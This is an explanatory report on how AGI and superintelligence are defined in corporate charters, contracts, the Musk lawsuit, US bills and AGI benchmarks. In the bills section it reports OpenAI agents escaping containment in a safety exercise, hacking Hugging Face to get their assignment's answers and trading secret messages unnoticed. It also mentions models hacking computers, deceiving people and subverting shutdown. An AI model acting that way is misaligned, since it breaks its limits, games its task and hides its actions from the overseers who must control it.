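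### AGI in a certificate of incorporation

Since the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires this type of company to pursue a public benefit alongside profit and to state that benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. OpenAI's stated purpose is its old mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general let the restructuring proceed on conditions, including that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

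Here AGI is part of a purpose, so no right begins or ends when AGI arrives, and the directors never have to declare that it has. The vague wording causes fewer problems than it would in a contract, because the directors can work toward the goal without agreeing on when they have reached it. But it also gives them wide discretion, since almost any product decision could plausibly help AGI benefit humanity.

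Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders who hold at least 2 percent of a private company can ask a court to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. The public cannot sue, although the mission is supposed to benefit it. At the $852 billion valuation that Tom's Hardware reported after the 2026 funding round, 2 percent was worth about $17 billion. Amazon and Microsoft hold enough to sue, but both invested to make money. If the company listed on a stock market, shares worth $2 million would be enough, so a pension fund or a wealthy critic could bring a case.

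### Google, DeepMind and control of AGI

DeepMind's founders sought control over AGI when they sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019 that the two sides had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. The agreement reportedly put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. Neither company has published the agreement, a definition of AGI or the names of the panel's members.

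If Hodson's account is right, the agreement went further than OpenAI's clause with Microsoft, because it would keep AGI from the laboratory's owner rather than from a licensee. It would also be harder to enforce, because Google controls DeepMind and therefore one side of the contract. Someone outside Google's chain of command, such as a founder who had signed personally, would need the right to sue. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought more legal independence. The founders would have had less reason to seek it if they had thought the 2014 agreement was enough.

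### Musk asks a court to find that GPT-4 is AGI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in a California state court in February 2024. Among other things, he asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He sought the same ruling for Q*, a rumored research project, and for OpenAI's later models.

The complaint cited GPT-4's exam scores and a 2023 paper by Microsoft's own researchers. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and "still incomplete" version of an AGI system. The paper was awkward evidence because a license that excludes AGI doesn't obviously exclude an incomplete version of it. GPT-4 also fell well short of the charter's definition.

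Musk also had a procedural problem, because the contract was between OpenAI and Microsoft, neither of which thought that GPT-4 was AGI, and it left the decision to OpenAI's board. Musk argued in his complaint that the directors appointed after Altman's firing and return in November 2023 lacked the expertise and independence to decide. Even if that were true, a judge might have told OpenAI to appoint better directors instead of making the decision.

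No judge ruled on the request. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court that August. The new case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk could have won it without anyone deciding what AGI is, because the question on the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, was whether OpenAI's co-founders had misused his donations and broken their promises to enrich themselves.

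AGI came up at the trial only as part of the history. The exhibits and testimony were better evidence of how the parties understood the Microsoft clause than anything made public earlier, though the two companies dropped the clause at about the time testimony began.

On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. It had heard three weeks of testimony but did not rule on the merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The nine jurors' verdict was unanimous but only advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury also found that Musk had sued too late on his claim that Microsoft aided the breach. Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported. The first issue in an appeal would be when Musk should have known about the alleged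 wrong, which has nothing to do with AGI.

### How a judge would read an undefined "AGI"

If OpenAI had sent Amazon its notice and the redacted definition turned out to be only "OpenAI achieves AGI," any dispute would go under the contract to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge decides cases without a jury.

The judge would start with the plain meaning of the words, as a reasonable outsider would understand them. If only one reading were reasonable, the judge would look no further. But "AGI" almost certainly has more than one reasonable reading, because dictionaries, companies and researchers define it differently, so the judge would then look at evidence from outside the contract.

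Part of that evidence is trade usage, the meaning a term has among people in the business. The classic example is *Frigaliment* (1960), in which a Swiss buyer ordered "chicken" from a New York seller and received old stewing hens. The buyer argued that in the trade "chicken" meant a young bird. Witnesses disagreed, so the judge looked at government regulations, the parties' messages and the price, which was too low for young birds. The buyer lost because it had the burden of proof and the evidence was not clear enough. Expert witnesses could also testify about how AI researchers use "AGI", but their testimony couldn't settle what a contract means because usage varies.

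The parties' own dealings would probably count for more. Each side would produce drafts, emails and slides from the negotiations. OpenAI might cite its charter, while Amazon might cite the $100 billion profit test in the 2023 Microsoft agreement and argue that OpenAI had accepted a commercial meaning of AGI. Altman's remark on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" would help Amazon. If the contract used AGI in that sense, the condition would already have been met when the contract was signed, and courts avoid readings that make a condition pointless. Amazon could argue that the parties must have meant something more demanding.

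When the arguments over an ambiguous contract term are evenly balanced, courts sometimes read the term against whoever drafted it. Amazon and OpenAI's contract excludes that rule and treats both companies as its drafters. OpenAI would therefore lose such a dispute, because it would be claiming the money and would have the burden of proof. In most AGI clauses, an unclear definition favors the party that wants the existing arrangement to continue.

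The judge might also find the term too vague to enforce. Courts are reluctant to do this when two well-advised companies clearly meant to make a deal, and this contract calls for the court to reform an unenforceable provision so that it is enforceable as far as the law allows. The judge could therefore write a definition of AGI that neither side had proposed.

Good faith matters most where a contract gives one side the decision, as the 2019 Microsoft agreement did. A judge would ask whether OpenAI's board had reached its view honestly and on some reasonable basis, not whether it was right about AGI. The decision would be hard to overturn if the board had consulted its scientists, tested the model and written down its reasons, but much easier to overturn if it had declared AGI without any tests a week before a large payment fell due.

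### A court, a board or an appointed expert

A court is the most independent of the three. It can force both sides to hand over documents, and it publishes its reasons. But it acts only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and it is slow. Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical-robot company Auris Health in 2019 and promised the sellers extra payments if Auris's robots reached certain milestones. The sellers later sued, and in 2024 the Court of Chancery awarded them more than $1 billion. The ruling shows that judges can handle technical milestones, but AI companies can release several generations of models in five years, so a court might rule that a model was AGI after the company had stopped selling it.

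A company's board can decide quickly whether AGI has been reached, and it can see test results and unreleased models that outsiders can't. Its conflict of interest may push it to declare AGI early, but it would have reason to delay if it feared new regulation or a duty to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

An appointed expert, or a panel, can combine technical knowledge with some independence, provided that neither party controls the appointment. The wording of the appointment matters a great deal, because if the contract makes the expert's opinion the trigger, that opinion counts even if it is wrong. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2016), a merger of two pipeline companies could close only if Energy Transfer's own law firm gave an opinion that part of the deal would be tax-free. Energy Transfer had come to regret the merger, and the firm declined to give the opinion. Without deciding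 the tax question, the Court of Chancery found that the lawyers had acted in good faith and let Energy Transfer out of the merger.

Delaware courts also distinguish experts from arbitrators. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an expert settles a question of fact and a judge interprets the contract. That distinction could have limited the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in October 2025. Its members might have been able to test whether a system outperformed humans, but not to decide which work was "economically valuable" or how much of it made up "most".

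## AGI and superintelligence in bills and statutes

A bill now before the US Congress would send people to prison for building AI that meets a definition almost as loose as the one in OpenAI's 2019 contract. Companies can renegotiate a definition that no longer suits them, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, but a criminal statute binds people who never agreed to its wording.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

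Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Cappelletti (2026) considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and it has not become law.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, a level above AGI. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first defined it with a lower threshold. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the announcement, applied the term to any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, or that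 could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is AGI in the ordinary sense, so this wording would have banned AGI under another name. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said the model could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the bill had been in force, prosecutors could have used that remark as evidence.

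The sponsors seem to have raised the bill's threshold for superintelligence before introducing it. The September 3 summary used "match or exceed" and "a broad range". Cappelletti, writing for the Associated Press, described the introduced version as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also has "exceeds". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, wrote that the system must beat people in "most domains or tasks". Reporters may simply have dropped "match" to shorten the phrase, as Sanders's own staff did. Their press release from the same day as the summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promised a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence". The change from "a broad range"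 to "most" is better evidence of redrafting, because a reporter would have little reason to make it.

The difference could decide a case. Suppose a court had a list of 100 mental tasks, and a system did as well as people on 30 and better on another 20. It would match or exceed people on half the list, from tax law to translation, which is surely a broad range, but it would exceed them on only a fifth, which is far short of most. Neither version, as described, specifies the tasks. Like the 2019 contract, both also leave open whether to compare the system with average people or experts.

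The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" addresses a problem in the invented clause about the trained clerk, where a model did the job only after engineers connected it to a calendar and an email account. If making those connections takes an afternoon, the model alone would qualify. So would a model that has an ability but refuses to use it, since people who hold a model's weights can often remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning. But the summary doesn't specify who must find the modification easy, and what is easy for a company with ten thousand chips may be impossible for a hobbyist. Outsiders also keep finding new ways to get better results from old models, so a model that was legal on release could become illegal two years later even if its developer hasn't changed it.

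The summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity, but "undermining" is also a loose term. A foreign power could undermine a government with a disinformation campaign without humanity losing control of its affairs.

### The precursor traits

Most of the bill's reach comes from a separate ban on systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them, Del Schlangen wrote in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one, and using it only inside a company would count as deploying it. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five of the traits:

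- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

This list makes the choice between "match" and "exceed" look much less important, because a system far below human level could have one of the traits. In 2019 researchers at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University built Pluribus, a poker program that took less than $150 worth of computing to train and deceived some of the best players in the world by bluffing. A judge could avoid the absurd result of banning such a program by reading "could lead to" as a limit on the list, so that only deception that might help bring about superintelligence counts. If the phrase is instead the general test and the six traits are only examples, the ban becomes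 far wider, because a longer memory or a faster chip could also lead to superintelligence.

The words "possess" and "fund" would extend the ban beyond the laboratories. A university that keeps a copy of a downloadable model with one of the traits would possess it, and a venture fund that invests in the developer might count as funding it.

### The pause and the penalties

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice that many. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final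 approval before public release, according to Roll Call.

Although a number determines when the pause starts, its end depends on politics, because a cabinet department needs money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed secretary. A Congress that wanted the pause to last could keep the department short of staff, while one that disliked the pause could hardly end it by withholding the department's funding.

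Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The summary does not define this phrase, which usually means that the state dissolves a company or revokes its right to operate. According to Reason, reckless violations would be crimes as well as intentional ones. In US criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. That could include a developer who saw signs of a banned trait in their own tests and released the model without investigating further.

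Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties may be similar, but an AI developer could be unsure whether the law covers its system, whereas someone building a nuclear weapon would know what it was.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's wording

Some of the Ban Act's language appeared a year earlier in a milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit," all three of these characteristics: it can operate effectively on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it has a potential capacity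 to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The Ban Act's September 3 summary has the same phrase about easy modification as the 2025 definition, and the same nine words from "match" to "across". Two drafters would not arrive at both independently, so either Sanders and Casar's staff borrowed from Hawley and Blumenthal or both teams borrowed from someone else. But in the Ban Act, human-level ability alone meets the definition, and self-modification is now one of the precursor traits, any of which is enough for a ban. A chatbot that matched people at most mental tasks but could neither work alone for long nor alter itself would meet the 2026 summary's definition but not the 2025 one.

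Little in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill depends on the word "superintelligence", because its duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or that released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The bill defines "deploy" as providing access to people outside the company, so unlike the Ban Act, it would not stop a laboratory from using its strongest model internally.

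The bill addresses superintelligence only in the department's reports to Congress. The department would assess how close the tested systems had come to superintelligence and draft options for preventing or managing it, up to and including nationalization. The energy secretary could propose replacing the 10^26 threshold, but only Congress could approve the change, so the number would be hard to manipulate and slow to update. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, welcomed the bill because it would help the government keep up with a fast-changing field.

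The senators also copied Congress's older definition of AI, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD had dropped two years earlier. Supporters of such bills fear machines that pursue goals no human gave them, but the developer of such a machine could argue that it was not AI under the bill. The argument would probably fail, since engineers set some objective in training, but deleting "human-defined" would have ruled it out.

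### AGI in defense law

The term AGI has entered US law mainly through legislation about the Defense Department. In July 2025, two senators introduced S. 2604, a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the department. The bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to the tracking service BillTrack50. The committee would have assessed where AGI was heading, its military uses and the threats it might pose, and drafted a strategy for adopting it, according to LegisTrack's *S 2604*.

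The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the secretary of defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's name no longer included AGI, but its duties still included studying technologies that could enable AGI.

As with OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, no company's rights depend on whether AGI has arrived. If the committee's members disagree about what AGI means, the worst result is a muddled report, though that could still influence what the Pentagon buys.

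The Pentagon bill used "AGI" for an ability that the other two bills' drafters called superintelligence:

| Text | Term | Ability required | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, July 2025 | AGI | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | A Pentagon committee studies it |
| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, operate alone for long periods, and potentially alter itself beyond human control | The Energy Department reports to Congress |
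| Ban Act summary, September 3, 2026 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or be able to disempower humanity | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Ban Act as introduced, according to press reports | Superintelligence | Exceed people in most domains or tasks, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

### Models already in use

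Schlangen's main argument in Reason is that the Ban Act would outlaw models people use today. The best evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when they introduced it that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. Schlangen also cites METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling accelerates research "greatly", but that qualifier doesn't apply to "automate".

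A defense lawyer would reply that the trait concerns automating "the process" of AI research, which suggests all of it, from choosing the question to judging the result. On that reading, a model that writes code while engineers decide what to build automates only part of the process. The reading is reasonable, and the sponsors' remarks would not bind a court. The argument would help less with hacking because, according to Sanders's office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI broke into other companies' systems.

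The sponsors apparently meant to cover existing systems. In their summary, the new agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" such as subverting shutdown commands, which implies that inspectors would find such capabilities and that developers could remove them. Developers would have to get rid of a whole system only if it were superintelligence, and the agency would supervise that too. Because the Constitution forbids punishing people for things they did before a law existed, developers could go to prison for keeping today's models but not for having trained them.

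Sanders and Casar drafted the ban broadly because they think a ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, since officials would have to enforce it against a machine that could outwit them. The listed traits are supposed to appear earlier, and some already have. In July 2026 the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

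The press release also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause or stop development if their systems outran their safeguards, and presents the bill as holding the companies to their word. This overstates the resemblance, because each company would have judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, while the ban on precursor traits, as Schlangen describes it, would apply however good the safeguards were. Casar responds in Roll Call that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

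Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes that would consider it a minor problem if the definition mistakenly covered some harmless systems.

Some people who share much of the sponsors' concern objected to the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wrote on the day of the announcement that he could see a case for a pause lasting years and that the country needed an AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban that the United States would impose only on itself. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously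 and called for a "more measured approach".

In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Act, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A skinny bill would therefore still need wording that separates a model that improves AI from one that only helps an engineer do so.

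### The rule against vague criminal laws

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people under a law too vague to follow. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court asked whether ordinary people could understand what the law prohibited and whether it gave police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

A law can be very broad without being vague. A ban on all computers would be far too broad, but everyone would know what it covered. Schlangen's complaint about today's models is largely about breadth, and it could even hurt a company that argued vagueness in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that people whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is unclear for others. A laboratory whose model plainly hacked into computers would therefore not succeed by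 citing the poker program.

The Court also explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when nobody can identify the fact that must be proved, not when that fact is hard to prove. Whether a model can give real help to someone designing a nerve agent is hard to prove, but a jury would know what it was looking for. The pause at 10^25 operations is even clearer. "A broad range of domains" is vaguer, because two honest juries could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the system qualified. Changing "a broad range of" to "most" would help only a little while nobody knows which domains to count.

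"Could lead to" is the weakest wording in the bill if it has any independent effect. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and then estimate how dangerous it was. The Court said it had no objection to laws about the risk created by a defendant's actual conduct. A judge deciding whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence would have to imagine a machine that doesn't exist and how the system in the case might lead to it. Researchers who specialize in the question disagree about how that would happen.

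Readers cannot work out what the bill covers from the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence." In the week the sponsors introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would use the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A statutory definition overrides ordinary usage, so the bill's coverage depends entirely on its definition.

A recklessness requirement would help the government, because courts are more forgiving of a vague law when the defendant must at least have known of the risk. However, it is hard to knowingly ignore a risk that nobody can describe. It would also help if regulators clarified the law before anyone went on trial. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court gave weight to a business's ability to ask officials what a rule meant. The Ban Act's pause would begin before there was a department to ask,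 and any prosecution brought before the department issued rules would rest on the Act's text alone.

A court probably wouldn't throw out the whole act. It could strike the general phrase and keep the listed traits, or narrow the law to its clearest cases, as the Supreme Court did with a federal fraud statute in *Skilling v. United States* (2010). Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has almost no vagueness problem, because its penalties are fines and its trigger is a numerical threshold.

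### Numbers in proposed treaties

Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Most drafts of such agreements use the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, where the Ban Act describes abilities. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept a foreign judge's view of human-level performance or hand over their best models for testing, but they might agree to let inspectors count chips and check how long the chips ran.

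Proposed limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). PauseAI, a campaign group, would stop training beyond the level of GPT-4 unless developers could guarantee safety, and uses 10^25 FLOP as one measure of that level. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

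Part of the gap comes from their different aims. Aguirre wants to keep powerful AI tools but prevent systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy, so he set his cap above the largest training runs of early 2025. He also proposed a limit on the computing speed at which anyone may run a model. The institute's researchers want to stop AI from advancing at all for a long time, so they set their limit below the compute used to train models already on sale. They add a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of a finished model.

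The rest is largely a disagreement about how much room to leave for better training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings, in under seven years, so a developer could then do with 10^24 FLOP what takes 10^27 today. A treaty meant to last for decades would have to start with a low limit, lower its limit over time or restrict research into better methods. The institute's draft restricts such research, which would be much harder to police than chips because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard.

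A low limit is also harder to verify. Nvidia's H100, a common chip in AI data centers, performs about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand of them at full speed would reach 10^24 operations in 12 days but would need 32 years to reach 10^27. Inspectors enforcing Aguirre's cap could concentrate on the world's largest data centers. To enforce the institute's limit, they would have to find installations that fit in an ordinary building, so the draft calls for monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which could reach 10^24 in about two years.

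## Tests that could show whether AGI has been reached

Inspectors can apply a definition based on hardware by counting chips, but applying one based on ability requires comparing a system with people. OpenAI's charter and its 2019 contract with Microsoft call for comparing performance on economically valuable work. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2604 and the Ban Act mostly call for comparing performance on mental tasks. Researchers have built tests of both kinds, though hardly any designed them for use in lawsuits.

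### Ten domains, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure that, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results. One version of the map lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They make ten domains from the rest, each worth 10 points out of 100:

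| Domain | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts that most educated people have met | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading documents, composing, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, guessing what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
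| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks fast | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The test suits the bills better than it suits the contract. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level ability and not economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. Their pass mark is modest in places. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, which covers what a well-educated adult might know, so GPT-6 Astra's 98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, would not add a point to GPT-5's total. The main obstacle was long-term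 memory. GPT-5 scored zero on those tasks, which include recalling a film that the user showed the system last weekend.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions and examples instead of a fixed exam, and expect people to grade systems themselves using the best tests available. This keeps the method from going out of date, but two graders can give the same system different total scores, and in court each side would hire its own grader.

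The weights matter even more. In the table's order, GPT-5 earned 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent of the available marks, for an unweighted average of 57. A drafter who thinks knowledge, literacy and mathematics matter most might give them 20 points each and divide the remaining 40 equally among the other seven domains. GPT-5 would then score 58 points on those three domains and 16 on the rest, for a total of 74. If the drafter instead gave 20 points each to the three memory domains, the total would be 44. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

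*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a different scoring rule that gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. A system with perfect mental scores and no body would score 50 percent.

Any average also lets a high score in one domain make up for a zero in another, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should be called AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory and would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

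Under the bills' wording, a system with that amnesia could still count as AGI. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition includes matching people across "most domains or tasks". If the ten domains were used to judge this, full marks in six would be enough, even with zeros in the other four. GPT-5 had full marks in two, so on this evidence it fell well short.

### Google DeepMind's percentiles

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has instead ranked systems by the share of people they outperform. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed five levels. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. The next three levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th percentile, and outperforming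 everyone. In 2023, the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging.

Morris and colleagues thought "Competent" fitted many existing definitions of AGI, but matched OpenAI's charter to the 99th-percentile level. The charter's wording doesn't require that level, though, because "outperform humans" can just as easily mean doing better than the typical person in the job. Morris and colleagues also did not specify what share of tasks a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people fail at some things too.

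In their view, a system counts as AGI once it can do the tasks, even if no one has put it to work. That does settle one question Reuters raised about the contract.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), also from Google DeepMind, replaced the levels with a profile of ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own knowledge). A large sample of people would take the same tests as the AI system under the same conditions, and the system would get a percentile for each faculty. Google DeepMind has scored only hypothetical systems this way. Several of the faculties don't yet have good private tests, and the company launched a public competition to build them (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

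The laboratory changed its comparison group between the two papers. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 profile uses a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Few people in the general sample can translate a Portuguese contract, so a system could do better than 95 percent of them and still do worse than half of all professional translators. The bills do not specify which group to use.

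Burnell and Hendrycks also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would generally test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and give the human volunteers the same ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think web search hides a weakness when a model relies on it because it can't recall facts reliably. A product with built-in search might therefore pass a test of the whole system but fail a test of the model's own abilities, the same problem raised by the example of the invented clerk.

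### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI described its own scale to employees in July 2024. The Decoder lists the levels as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, innovators that help invent things, and AI that can do the work of an entire organization. The levels describe kinds of use more than degrees of ability, and none is labeled AGI. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence would fit on the scale.

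WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI researchers had written a paper on the five-level scale, that the company had not released it, and that people involved thought it could complicate a declaration of AGI. OpenAI was then using the threat of a declaration in its talks with Microsoft. If OpenAI had publicly rated its best model at Level 2 and its board had declared AGI a few months later, Microsoft could have used the rating as evidence against the declaration. With no published scale, the board had to satisfy only the charter's wording.

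Morris and colleagues at DeepMind have a separate scale for autonomy, which treats it as something people choose to give a system rather than a result of the system's ability. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) was therefore unfair to DeepMind in complaining that neither its scale nor OpenAI's dealt with AI acting on its own initiative. The distinction between autonomy and ability matters for OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. A company could build a very able system, let it work only under close supervision, and say that it had not yet met the definition.

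### Puzzles with no instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The 2025 edition uses visual grid puzzles that are hard to solve by memorization, according to There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*. Dupple's *Super Human AI in 2026* (2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 85 percent on that edition, compared with 60 percent for people, but that leading models still scored below 1 percent on the interactive third edition, where people score 100 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

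Under a contract signed in May that used ARC-AGI-3 as its test, AGI could have counted as reached in September. Few people would think that result was right, because the puzzles test only one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them under on-the-spot reasoning, and full marks in that domain would have added only three points to GPT-5's total. A very low score on puzzles that ordinary people solve is good evidence against a claim of AGI, but a high score removes only one objection to it.

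### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an evaluation organization, measures AI models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. It pays skilled people to do software and research tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. According to the blog emptysqua.re, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. METR then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

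The formula that METR (2026) gives for any other success rate *p* is

*horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

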